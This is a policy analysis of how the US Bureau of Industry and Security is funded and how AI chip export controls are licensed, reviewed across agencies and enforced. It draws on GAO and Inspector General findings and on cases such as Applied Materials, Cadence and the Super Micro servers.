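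| Energy Department | Energy and Water bill | Runs supercomputers and AI research at national laboratories; reviews export licenses | $54.2B for the department in the Senate's FY2027 draft |
| Homeland Security Investigations | Homeland Security bill | Investigates smuggling | Part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement's budget |
| State Department | State and Foreign Operations bill | Licenses arms exports; reviews BIS applications | Part of State's operating budget, plus registration fees |
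| Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | Treasury's part of the Financial Services bill | Reviews foreign purchases of US technology companies | Treasury appropriation, plus filing fees |

Only the AI center and the National Security Division compete with BIS under the same spending ceiling every year. The center is part of NIST, which, like BIS, is part of Commerce, so the heads of the center and BIS both answer to Lutnick. The center's evaluations of Chinese AI models can help BIS judge whether the chip controls are working.

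Congress has provided far more money for making chips in the United States than for enforcing controls on their export. The 2022 CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. The factory money is about 166 times BIS's FY2026 budget. But it didn't come out of BIS's funding, because Congress provided it outside the annual CJS bill, and ending the program wouldn't change the CJS ceiling.

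The committee on foreign investment charges companies a filing fee for large deals, a source of money that BIS lacks. The fee rises with the size of the deal, and the maximum was $300,000 when Congress created it. An increase in deals can therefore bring in some money to review them.

#### Prosecutors need money too

The National Security Division competes with BIS for funding, but BIS also depends on it as a partner. The division's lawyers handle espionage and terrorism cases as well as export controls. Between FY2023 and FY2026, its budget fell 12 percent, from $133.5 million to $117.2 million, while BIS's rose 23 percent.

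The House bill would continue this pattern, giving the division an additional $3.8 million, an increase of 3.2 percent, while raising BIS's funding by 91.5 percent. Local US Attorneys' offices, which also bring these cases, would get 4.9 percent more. Some of the larger criminal cases that BIS's new agents build could then have to wait for a prosecutor.

The request gives the division only slightly more, at $123.0 million. Part of that increase may not add capacity, since the administration also proposed ending a separate fund for joint law-enforcement work and moving its costs to several Justice offices, including the division.

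#### The Pentagon's renamed AI office

On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's existing programs, contracts and partnerships continue as before. The programs include the Maven Smart System, which accounts for part of the Pentagon's $58.5 billion request for AI. The new name follows an executive order requiring agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so it doesn't indicate a new program or new funding.

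The name change could still make spending harder to follow, because a search of budget documents for "artificial intelligence" may miss newer programs. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts want the office to publish as much about itself as it did under its old name.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will coordinate federal work on AI and report to Trump and his chief of staff. The other members named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none are from Commerce.

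The announcement of the Super Intelligence Force included no budget. Under its charter, the Force will review AI risks and suggest how the government could respond better "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. This suggests the Force will borrow staff from its members' agencies, at least at first. Money for a new program would probably have to come through an existing agency and one of the twelve spending bills.

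In his main job, Clayton oversees the National Intelligence Program's budget. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* reports that Congress provided $78.1 billion for the program that year. That is more than 330 times what Congress gave BIS, but the money is for intelligence programs and should not be counted as part of the Force's budget.

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as protecting American AI from foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters. The task force will work with Clayton's group, and its announcement didn't mention new money either. Any lawyers it takes from the National Security Division will come from an office whose budget has been shrinking.

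These groups could affect BIS's budget sooner through their advice than by competing for money. Clayton has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role the federal government should play. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027, when the new Congress may still be writing the FY2027 bills. A recommendation to police chip exports more heavily would help BIS. The report could also recommend a new AI program outside BIS, which would give appropriators another request to fund.

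### Who lobbies for BIS?

BIS's most visible outside supporter is Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, is a former congressman. The group's April 2026 letter asked for more enforcement officers and better technology at BIS. The group sent copies to the four leaders of the CJS subcommittees, who would have to find the $215 million.

In its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the President for the BIS increase without mentioning that the same budget request would cut NIST by more than half, and it didn't suggest which agency should get less. Yet the group also cares about NIST, and Washington Trade & Tariff Letter described Carson in 2025 as a vocal opponent of cuts to technical and security staff at both agencies. Lobbyists normally avoid saying whose budget should shrink because it would make enemies, but this leaves appropriators with the hardest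 part of the decision, which is choosing what to cut.

In Congress, the clearest support for BIS came from six Senate Banking Committee Democrats, who objected when the White House withheld the agency's $20 million in 2025. They warned that this amounted to declaring "open season on U.S. technology". Their committee oversees export controls but doesn't write the CJS bill. DeLauro, Collins and Murray also objected, but mainly to the White House choosing which emergency money to accept, and they would have objected to that whichever agency had lost money.

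BIS has few natural supporters in members' districts. By contrast, NSF funds universities across the country, and NASA has major centers and contractors in many states. The House bill includes $1.075 billion for 1,226 local projects that individual members requested, five times BIS's increase. Members can more easily show voters a new police radio system or research building than an additional export-control agent in Singapore.

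Exporters have little reason to push for the FY2027 increase, because they want faster license decisions and almost none of the money is for ordinary licensing. Some may also not want BIS to have 290 more agents.

### Do the agencies fight each other?

There is little public evidence of agencies fighting over this money. NOAA, NIST and BIS all belong to Commerce, and Lutnick had to defend the department's whole request, including the cuts. The heads of NASA and NSF also work for a President who proposed cutting their budgets. Officials in that position rarely tell Congress that another agency should get less.

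Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they agree. Any arguments probably took place inside Commerce and at the White House budget office before the President published his request, and those discussions are mostly private. The White House and Congress fought publicly over the withholding of BIS's $20 million in 2025, but no rival agency is known to have received the money.

There is much better evidence that appropriators make their own choices. Both chambers started from the same request. The House accepted the President's figure for BIS, rejected his increase for the census and restored NASA's budget to its current level. The Senate trimmed BIS slightly, accepted most of the census increase and protected NSF. The chambers would not have differed in this way if the request or the size of the ceiling had decided the outcome. Their disagreement over BIS was even larger in FY2026.

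BIS's budget depends heavily on a few subcommittee leaders, and the midterms will change who holds those posts. Senator Chris Van Hollen was the senior Democrat on the Senate's CJS subcommittee when Carson wrote to him in April, which puts him in line to chair it in January. He also signed the 2025 letter defending BIS's $20 million. But he represents Maryland, where NOAA and NIST have their headquarters and NASA has one of its largest centers, so he will also have strong reasons to protect BIS's rivals for funding.

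## Who else has a say over chip exports, and where do the agencies clash?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licenses for chip exports, but the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can object to any of them, and the President can overrule all four agencies. A bigger BIS budget would pay for only part of the system, because a license may have to wait for a Defense Department reviewer and a criminal case needs a Justice Department prosecutor.

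### How four departments review a license

In the earlier example of a $100 million order of AI servers for Malaysia, the government has 90 days after BIS registers the seller's application to decide it or send it to the President. President Clinton set that limit in December 1995 in Executive Order 12981, published in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995).

BIS has the first nine days to check the classification, ask for missing information and refer the application to the other departments. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. According to the current regulation, BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear proliferation, and State at a longer list that includes missile technology and terrorism. A department can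 tell BIS that it doesn't need to see certain kinds of application.

A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law behind them. If a department misses the 30-day deadline, BIS can treat it as having no objection, so a short-staffed reviewing office risks losing its say in the decision.

If the departments disagree about the Malaysian order, the dispute can go through three committees before it reaches the President.

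| Level | Chair | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | An official whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | The chair, after considering the departments' recommendations | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Commerce's assistant secretary for export administration | Majority vote of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State | 11 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | The Commerce Secretary | Majority vote of the four secretaries | 11 days |
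| President | — | The President | None |

A department has five days to appeal after each committee's decision. Together with the nine days for BIS and the 30 for the reviewers, these limits total exactly 90 days, so the deadline already allows time for a dispute to go through every level of appeal.

Real cases can take longer, because the time limits pause while the seller answers questions or an official checks the buyer abroad. The first committee may also overrun its deadline. The regulation gives the committee's chair at most 14 days, but BIS's web page *Operating Committee (OC)* describes 14 days as the average.

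Commerce has the most power in the Operating Committee, where the chair normally decides alone. The U.S. Code has a separate rule for some technologies, such as those in the hottest parts of jet engines. To help keep the chair neutral, a Department of Commerce order requires someone else to represent Commerce on the committee, but the Commerce Secretary still appoints the chair.

Higher up, Commerce has one of four votes. A majority takes three, so Commerce and Defense each need two allies to win. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA take part but don't vote.

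A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the department head must sign any later one. A Pentagon licensing officer who thinks the Malaysian buyer is a front therefore has five days to persuade a senior political appointee to appeal over one shipment, so most disputes probably end with the Operating Committee's chair.

Entity List decisions follow a similar path. A separate interagency committee votes on each proposed change within 30 days, and a department that loses the vote can appeal to the same two higher committees and then to the President. If a vote produces no majority in time, the proposal moves up a level, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

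### Missing records and deleted conditions

The reviewing departments rely on BIS for much of what they know about a foreign buyer, but GAO found in June 2025 that they often can't easily get that information. BIS handles applications in its own unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through Defense's classified system. BIS's background reports on foreign buyers are on a separate classified website that few people at Defense or Energy can open. Because BIS doesn't copy the reports into the Defense system, Energy officials don't always know that a report exists. An Energy reviewer could therefore recommend approving the Malaysian order without seeing what BIS had found about the buyer.

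Some reviewers recommend denial to start a dispute, because BIS then has to share more information before the committee meets. This takes up time on both sides and means that the number of denial recommendations overstates how often the other departments really oppose an export.

BIS acknowledged that no single system holds everything the reviewers need. It suggested either changing its own system to transfer documents automatically or building a classified portal for all reviewers. But it said that adding functions to the Defense system was Defense's job. Defense officials replied, in effect, that their system was supposed to be everyone's official database and BIS doesn't use it that way. A full repair may need money from two spending bills, so neither department can easily do it alone.

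The second dispute is about license conditions, such as a ban on sending the goods on to China. Defense identified seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions the Operating Committee had already agreed to, without consulting the department that wanted them.

BIS disputed part of this. It said it eventually imposed conditions on two of the seven licenses. It also said that the conditions deleted from three others repeated promises the exporter had already made, and that those deleted from the last two concerned goods or uses that weren't in the application. BIS relied on a memo it had sent the other departments in 2014. According to Defense, the leaders of both departments agree that the memo doesn't let BIS remove conditions on its own.

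The explanation for the repeated promises is partly reasonable. Under the regulation, a license obtained with a false statement is void from the start, so a condition repeating the statement may add little. But an exporter can make a promise sincerely and break it a year later, and a written condition then gives investigators a clearer violation to prove. Asking Defense before deleting the conditions would also have taken very little effort.

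Seven licenses are a tiny share of the roughly 38,000 applications BIS processed in 2023. But there may be more deletions, because Defense found these by chance when its staff looked up old licenses as precedents for new ones.

BIS told GAO that it had agreed in 2023 to send disputed conditions to the committees instead of deleting them. GAO doubted this would solve the problem, because in Defense's seven cases BIS had removed the conditions after a committee had already dealt with them.

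GAO recommended that Commerce give reviewers access to all relevant information, consult them before changing conditions, and agree on new written guidance with them. Commerce accepted all three, but in December 2025 it said it would no longer take part in the follow-up, as it did on workforce planning. GAO still listed all three as open in April 2026. A small budget can't explain all of the inaction, because although a new computer system costs money, consulting Defense and rewriting a memo cost very little.

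### Who investigates export crimes?

If BIS grants the license and the servers end up in China, the bureau's agents can investigate, but so can two much larger agencies. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, handles smuggling into and out of the country. The FBI gets involved when a foreign government may be behind the purchase.

None of the three agencies leads all export cases. The agency that finds the lead usually starts the investigation and may bring in the others. Federal prosecutors then decide whether to bring criminal charges.

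Sharing a case can save BIS a lot of money. HSI can follow shipping records and the FBI can use its counterintelligence sources, and BIS doesn't pay for either. BIS contributes its engineers and its knowledge of the rules. The bureau had only about 150 agents in 2025, so it gains a good deal from sharing. But it doesn't control the other agencies' staff, and it can lose investigators outside its own budget if HSI moves them to immigration cases.

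Overlap also creates risks. HSI might seize a shipment that BIS agents were following to its real buyer, or two agencies might question the same witness without knowing it. The agencies also have a reason to compete for credit, because each uses its results to justify its budget.

There is little public evidence of how often such clashes happen. The Obama administration took the problem seriously enough to propose a single agency to coordinate enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System* (2013). The administration also set up an export enforcement coordination center at the Department of Homeland Security, where agencies can check whether another agency is already investigating the same target.

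#### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

In February 2023, the Justice and Commerce departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop hostile governments from acquiring advanced American technology. It put BIS agents, the FBI, HSI and federal prosecutors into joint teams in about a dozen metropolitan areas. Its early cases involved procurement networks for Russia and Iran and the theft of software code for China.

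Prosecutors who work with the same agents from the start can tell them what evidence they need, which may keep BIS from spending months on a case nobody will take to court. The arrangement works only if each agency keeps lending people to it.

In June 2025, GAO still described the strike force as part of BIS's enforcement work. It is unclear whether the group was still operating as a separate unit in late 2026. Its work partly overlaps with that of the Justice Department's new Super Intelligence Task Force.

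#### One set of facts, two outcomes

Companies can face cases from both BIS and the Justice Department at the same time. The software maker Cadence admitted 61 violations in its civil case in July 2025 and pleaded guilty in a criminal one, according to Miller & Chevalier.

BIS and the Justice Department reached different conclusions about Bosch, the German engineering company. In June 2026 BIS imposed a civil penalty of about $36 million because two Bosch subsidiaries had supplied sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without US licenses. The Justice Department declined to pursue the company, citing its voluntary disclosure, its cooperation and how quickly it fixed the problem.

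This doesn't necessarily mean the agencies disagreed. Prosecutors must show that a company broke the law willfully, which BIS doesn't have to do. Letting a company that confesses avoid criminal charges also encourages others to come forward, which gives BIS cases its agents would otherwise have to find.

### Chip decisions made at the White House

Executive Order 12981 lets agencies escalate disputes to the President, but decisions on AI chips have often started with him. Trump himself announced the decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its licensing policy for some advanced chips, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

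The clearest example is the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, which is also why the Malaysian order needs a license. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. Treasury isn't one of the departments that vote on ordinary license disputes.

Other agencies normally help with chip export rules. GAO reported in 2024 that Commerce had worked with six of them on the 2022 and 2023 chip rules. BIS much less often announces that someone else wrote a rule. The bureau may have wanted to show that the White House was behind the rule, or to distance itself from the rule.

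Either way, BIS has to process the resulting license applications with stopgap money, and the offices that wrote the rule don't have to provide the staff. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds license requirements for advanced computing items sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

Trade negotiations have also overridden the bureau's plans. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List and certain other lists. Without this rule, a listed company can easily avoid the controls by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. Miller & Chevalier report that within two months BIS suspended the rule until November 2026 because of talks with China.

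No department can do much about such interventions. The 1995 order is only meant to improve "the internal management of the executive branch" and gives nobody a right to sue over it. A President can also amend or replace the order.

There is still a good case for White House control. A large chip sale can affect military planning, trade talks and relations with allies, and no single department is responsible for all three. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) recommended handling export control through the same system as other national-security policy. Under its plan, a presidential directive would set the policy and interagency groups would carry it out, with the departments keeping "a strong voice". That standing system, though, would give officials more warning than a President deciding one deal at a time.

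#### Congress wants a say too

Some members of Congress want to review individual chip sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). As introduced, the bill would make Commerce notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China, and Congress could block the license during that time.

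Blocking a sale would be hard because Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, which the President can veto, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The bill's more practical effect would be to give Congress a month's notice of each planned sale, which could be embarrassing enough to stop some of them.

A simpler approach is to ban the sales by law. As of November 23, a proposed Senate amendment to the annual defense policy bill would prohibit exports of some of the most powerful chips to China and certain other countries. The House-passed version had no comparable provision. A ban would remove the President's discretion over those chips. BIS would no longer review license applications for them, but its agents would still have to catch smugglers.

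Congress also has to know what BIS is doing before it can object. On July 23, 2026, Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand information from the administration about its enforcement of AI chip controls on China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

### Should export controls stay at Commerce?

The Commerce Secretary oversees both BIS, which restricts exports, and the International Trade Administration, which promotes them. BIS's own official purpose is to advance national security and foreign policy, but also "economic objectives" and American leadership in technology.

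Critics can point out that the review process favors Commerce. The department chairs every committee, BIS controls much of the information, and a reviewer who doesn't respond by the deadline is treated as having no objection. A commerce secretary trying to announce large export deals also has reason to dislike a licensing office that delays them.

But export controls depend on knowing what companies make, who buys it and whether a foreign competitor could supply it instead. Commerce deals with those companies every day. If the United States blocks a sale that a foreign firm then makes, China gets the equipment anyway and an American company loses the business. Defense might block too many sales, because lost exports don't come out of its budget. Under the current system, at least one department has to consider both security and lost business, and three others can object.

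GAO's findings are consistent with the critics' suspicion of bias toward exporters, but outdated computer systems and an unclear memo could produce the same failures. Better evidence would be a count of how often the Operating Committee's chair approves a license that Defense wanted to deny. That count would need careful interpretation, since some of Defense's denials are only requests for information.

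The tension between promoting and restricting exports also extends beyond Commerce. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting complete American AI systems to friendly countries while closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and any department that ran BIS would have to follow both instructions.

#### Where else could the bureau go?

Any new home for BIS would have its own drawbacks. The State Department already licenses arms exports, but it might trade a license for diplomatic favors. An independent agency would have no export deals to promote, but it would also have no cabinet secretary to argue for its budget. At Defense, BIS could work more closely with the people who study China's military, but exporters might be less willing to share their plans.

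A move to Defense would also mean that BIS competes for money with submarine and missile programs instead of NASA and the FBI. Its current budget equals 0.03 percent of the Defense bill, about a tenth of its share of the CJS bill. An extra $215 million would therefore be easier to find in the Defense bill, but also easier to overlook.

Moving BIS to another department would also be slow. The Export Control Reform Act gives most of these powers to the Commerce Secretary, so Congress would have to amend it. BIS would probably lose some experienced staff in the move and have to connect its computers to yet another department's.

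The Obama administration wanted a single licensing agency, control list and computer system, along with the enforcement agency described above. The Congressional Research Service reported that by January 2013 the administration had concentrated on the list, taken first steps on the computer system and made no specific proposal for the licensing agency. Commerce and State still license separately, and reviewers still have to search several systems.

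Having the Operating Committee decide by majority vote would be a smaller change and might achieve more. The other three departments could then outvote Commerce at the first stage without a senior official having to sign an appeal. The President could probably arrange this for most cases by amending the 1995 order, at almost no cost. It might lead to more denials, but it would not affect decisions he makes himself.

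### The license bill of June 2026

The main current proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act, would keep BIS in the Commerce Department. Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2026. Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026) gives three reasons for the bill: advanced technology reaching China, slow license reviews, and confusion about "is-informed" letters.

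BIS uses an is-informed letter to tell a particular company that it needs a license for certain exports. The letter takes effect much faster than a regulation, but competitors and the public may never see it. Senator Kevin Cramer's office says in *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security* that the bill would put these letters through the normal interagency process and end each one within 60 days unless BIS published the restriction.

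The House version is weaker than that description. The *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), as Representative Michael McCaul introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in April, applies the interagency process to licenses that BIS considers under a letter. The 60 days start when BIS issues such a license. Read literally, the bill would allow a letter to stay unpublished for years if BIS never issued a license under it.

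BIS would also have to publish the standards its officers use when they start from a presumption of denial. That would help exporters judge whether applying is worthwhile and let Congress check whether BIS applies the standards consistently.

The House text requires advisory committees on eight subjects, including chips and AI. Security experts, industry specialists and academics would each get a third of the seats. Each committee would have to meet at least once every 120 days, or about 24 meetings a year in total, and BIS would have to send the minutes to Congress. The technical advice could help BIS, but the text provides no money for organizing the committees. Bennet (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*, says the Senate bill would "boost funding". In his own statement, Kim treats the money separately, as something he is seeking through the appropriations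 process.

Two other proposals aim to speed up decisions. A bipartisan bill from Representatives Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa would require BIS to decide license applications within 90 days, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. The 1995 order already contains a 90-day limit, so a new one would achieve little unless it allowed fewer pauses or BIS had enough staff to meet it. The bill's requirement for a GAO audit of license reviews may be more useful. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly want faster decisions on the Entity List, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation’s Entity List* (2026).

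The license bill has the broadest documented support of the three. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 1, and McCaul also offered it as an amendment to a larger House bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Any of the three bills not enacted by January 3, 2027 will expire with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced.

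## How do budget limits shape the enforcement of chip controls?

Budget limits make the enforcement of chip controls slow and selective. In its FY2026 request, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that its agents averaged 26 cases and 19 leads each. A case generally takes four to five years. The bureau also has few people abroad who can check where AI servers have gone. But some of its failures, such as poor record-keeping, have little to do with money, and others depend on foreign governments.

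The earlier example of a $100 million order of AI servers shows where the shortages matter. Suppose the servers reached the data center in Malaysia and someone then shipped some of them to China.

### Noticing the diversion

Unless an employee or a competitor tips off BIS, an analyst has to spot something suspicious in millions of shipping records. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how analysts did this in FY2022 and FY2023. The audit covers goods diverted to Russia and Belarus, not chips bound for China, but weak guidance and old software presumably affect chip cases too.

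The analysts relied heavily on manual searches and spreadsheets. One looked at transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Most of the analysts the auditors interviewed didn't know about or didn't use the bureau's main guidance on which shipments count as high-risk. They also kept no records of why they picked particular shipments. Two analysts could therefore treat the same Malaysian order differently, and their supervisor couldn't find out why.

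More money would help with some of BIS's enforcement problems. BIS picks shipments to check using a system it originally designed to track investigations, and replacing it would be expensive. But getting analysts to read the existing guidance and keep notes would cost almost nothing.

Better software also can't search records that BIS doesn't have. Manufacturers assemble many AI servers outside the United States, and a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia normally creates no American export filing. For those servers, BIS depends more on tips, foreign governments and the sellers' own records.

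### Checking the servers in person

If a Malaysian order looks suspicious, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send someone to see whether the servers are still there. The number of these end-use checks has grown, and the BIS *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* records a jump that year.

| Fiscal year | End-use checks | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,033 | — |
| 2023 | 1,509 | — |
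| 2024 | more than 1,440 | 60 |
| 2025 | 1,840 | 73 |

Only 54 of the FY2025 checks took place before BIS decided on a license, or roughly one for every 565 applications it processed in calendar year 2025. BIS may be right to prefer visits after delivery, because a buyer who plans to resell the servers can look respectable beforehand, but the servers may already be gone by the time of the visit.

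In mid-2025, BIS had 12 export control officers abroad, in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa. Singapore was the only post in Southeast Asia and had at most three officers, since the other nine cities had at least one each. BIS had no officers in Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia, or anywhere in Africa or Latin America. By July 2026, Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials overseas, though his number may include people other than export control officers.

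Export control officers did about 88 percent of the FY2025 checks, or around 1,620. If there were 12 officers all year, each averaged about 135 checks, or two to three a week, on top of travel, reports and meetings with local officials. BIS also sends special agents from the United States to places without an officer, which takes them away from their cases at home.

Chips compete with other goods for these visits. In FY2023, 502 of the 1,509 checks, or a third, mainly concerned Russia or Belarus.

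#### What happens after the visit?

Of the 676 Russia and Belarus checks over two years, officials rated 544 favorable and 38 unfavorable. They rated the other 94, about one in seven, "unverified", meaning they couldn't complete the check. This can happen when a company refuses to cooperate or officials can't find it.

After an unfavorable check, an analyst should open an investigative lead. After an unverified one, the analyst should nominate the company for the Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that analysts didn't always take these steps and that supervisors didn't always require them to. In those cases, BIS paid for the visit but didn't use the result. Overwork may explain some of the lapses, but the auditors also found that BIS had no detailed written procedures for the checks.

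Even a favorable rating shows only where the Malaysian servers were on the day of the visit, and someone could move them the following week.

#### Checks inside China

US officials need the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce to visit a company there. The ministry can block a check by not scheduling it, even if the US posts more officers to Beijing.

BIS has tried to discourage governments from refusing end-use checks by penalizing the companies it can't check. According to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, since October 2022 BIS can put a company on the Unverified List if its government blocks a check. If the check is still incomplete 60 days later, BIS starts proceedings to put the company on the Entity List. This gives Chinese companies a reason to press their government to allow visits, and it costs BIS very little.

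Under the relaxed policy in the Federal Register (2026), BIS may now license chips such as Nvidia's H200 for sale in China, which makes its access to the country more important. If BIS approves such sales, it will have to check the chips there, where it has the least control over its visits.

### Building a case

If the visit to Malaysia reveals an empty room, an agent has to trace the servers, identify the people who moved them and collect evidence that will stand up in court.

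An agent who works 230 days a year and handles 26 cases can spend about nine days on each. With eight cases, the middle of the range BIS considers typical at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, the agent could spend almost 29 days on each.

The figure of 26 cases per agent is limited evidence of how busy agents are. It comes from a budget request to Congress, and another page of the same request gives 23. BIS doesn't explain what counts as a case or how much work one takes. An agent with 26 cases may be working on five of them while the rest wait for foreign records or a prosecutor's decision.

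Still, the figure gives a rough idea of how many cases BIS closes. About 150 agents with 26 cases each would have 3,900 cases, and if each case lasts four to five years, BIS would close 780 to 975 a year. In FY2025, its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions and 53 administrative actions, which would be 12 to 15 percent of the closed cases. Another 455 warning letters could account for about half. These shares are rough because one case can produce several convictions and two agents may count the same case. Some suspects were presumably innocent, so a low share doesn't prove that BIS lacked staff.

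Few of these cases involve AI chips. None of the first ten people on the bureau's list of FY2025 convictions had smuggled them. Their shipments included firearms and drones to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and a machine tool to Russia. An average caseload is therefore a poor measure of how much time BIS spends on chips, and leaders can move agents to chip cases without a bigger budget if they are willing to neglect other crimes.

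#### Waiting for an engineer

Before prosecutors can charge anyone over the Malaysian servers, someone has to determine that the shipment needed a license. This is harder for chips than for many other goods because BIS has changed the rules several times since 2022, so the answer depends on when the servers shipped.

GAO reports that BIS made 3,411 of these determinations in 2023, 54 percent more than in 2013, while the number of positions in Export Administration barely grew. At that rate, each of its 33 technical staff would have to make about 103 a year, or two a week. A routine determination may take an hour, but a disputed one may need weeks of work and then testimony in court. The ratio of engineers to agents suggests a bottleneck but doesn't prove one, because BIS doesn't publish how long agents wait for an answer.

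#### The five-year limit

The government generally has five years after an export violation to file criminal charges or begin a civil penalty case. The auditors' figure of four to five years for a whole case includes work after that filing, so agents don't always come close to the deadline. But if BIS first learns of the Malaysian diversion two years after it happens, an agent with 25 other cases has only three years left to file.

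Companies negotiating a settlement often agree to extend the deadline, but smugglers have no reason to. A shortage of agents could therefore favor the people BIS most wants to catch.

Recent results are also hard to judge because cases take so long. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus during FY2022 and FY2023, but the auditors counted only seven closed ones, too few to assess whether BIS followed its own enforcement policies.

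### Which cases does a small staff finish?

BIS's three best-known recent technology cases involve Applied Materials, Cadence and servers made by Super Micro. The table also includes Exyte, a German engineering company, as an example of a small case.

| | Applied Materials | Cadence | Super Micro servers | Exyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Chipmaking machines | Chip-design software and hardware | $2.5 billion of servers | Parts worth about $2.85 million |
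| Route or buyer | Through South Korea to the chipmaker SMIC | Entity List parties in China | Through companies in Southeast Asia to China | SMIC, within China |
| Conduct | March 2021 to June 2022 | February 2015 to April 2021 | Dates not in BIS's summary | Dates not in BIS's summary |
| Result | $252 million settlement, February 2026 | $95 million civil penalty and a guilty plea, July 2025 | Charges against three people, March 2026 | $1.5 million settlement, January 2026 |
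| Time from last violation to result | 3 years, 8 months | 4 years, 3 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did the company report itself? | Apparently not | Not in BIS's summary | Not in BIS's summary | Yes |

#### Applied Materials

BIS put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on the Entity List in 2020. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Applied Materials then sent ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon wafers, to its South Korean subsidiary for more assembly and testing. The subsidiary shipped them on to SMIC without a license.

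BIS alleged 54 of these shipments, of machines worth about $118 million. The legal question was whether the machines were still subject to American export rules after work in South Korea that might have changed their origin for customs purposes. BIS said they were.

This case was relatively easy for a small staff to handle. A large American company keeps contracts and shipping records, and it has lawyers who can produce them. Much of the dispute was about what the rules meant, so agents didn't have to find a hidden buyer. Even so, the settlement came almost four years after the last shipment and only 40 days before the fifth anniversary of the first. The timing may be a coincidence, or the parties may have extended the deadline.

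BIS hasn't said publicly how it first learned of the shipments. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum, which suggests it got no discount for reporting itself. Exyte did report itself and paid $1.5 million, when the maximum was over $5 million.

#### Cadence

The Justice Department dated Cadence's violations from February 2015 to April 2021, and the company pleaded guilty more than ten years after the first one. BIS describes the Chinese customers as critical to modernizing China's nuclear weapons, and they had years to use the software before anyone punished Cadence.

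A larger staff might have caught the company sooner, but we can't tell from the dates. A long delay is clearly a budget problem only if agents noticed the violation and had no time to pursue it. It could also mean that nobody noticed, or that the company's lawyers and the government spent years negotiating.

#### The Super Micro servers

Prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The charges remain allegations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which led the investigation jointly with another agency, calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

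This is the only one of the three large cases about finished AI hardware, and it most resembles the Malaysian example. Investigators had to look past the declared buyers and show that the defendants knew where the servers were going, which is harder than reading one company's export records. The case is also the only one without a final outcome.

#### What does the choice of cases show?

The two completed cases fit the idea that a small staff picks large companies with good records and plenty of money, but a large staff would want those cases too. The public also sees only the cases BIS finishes or charges, not the leads agents dropped.

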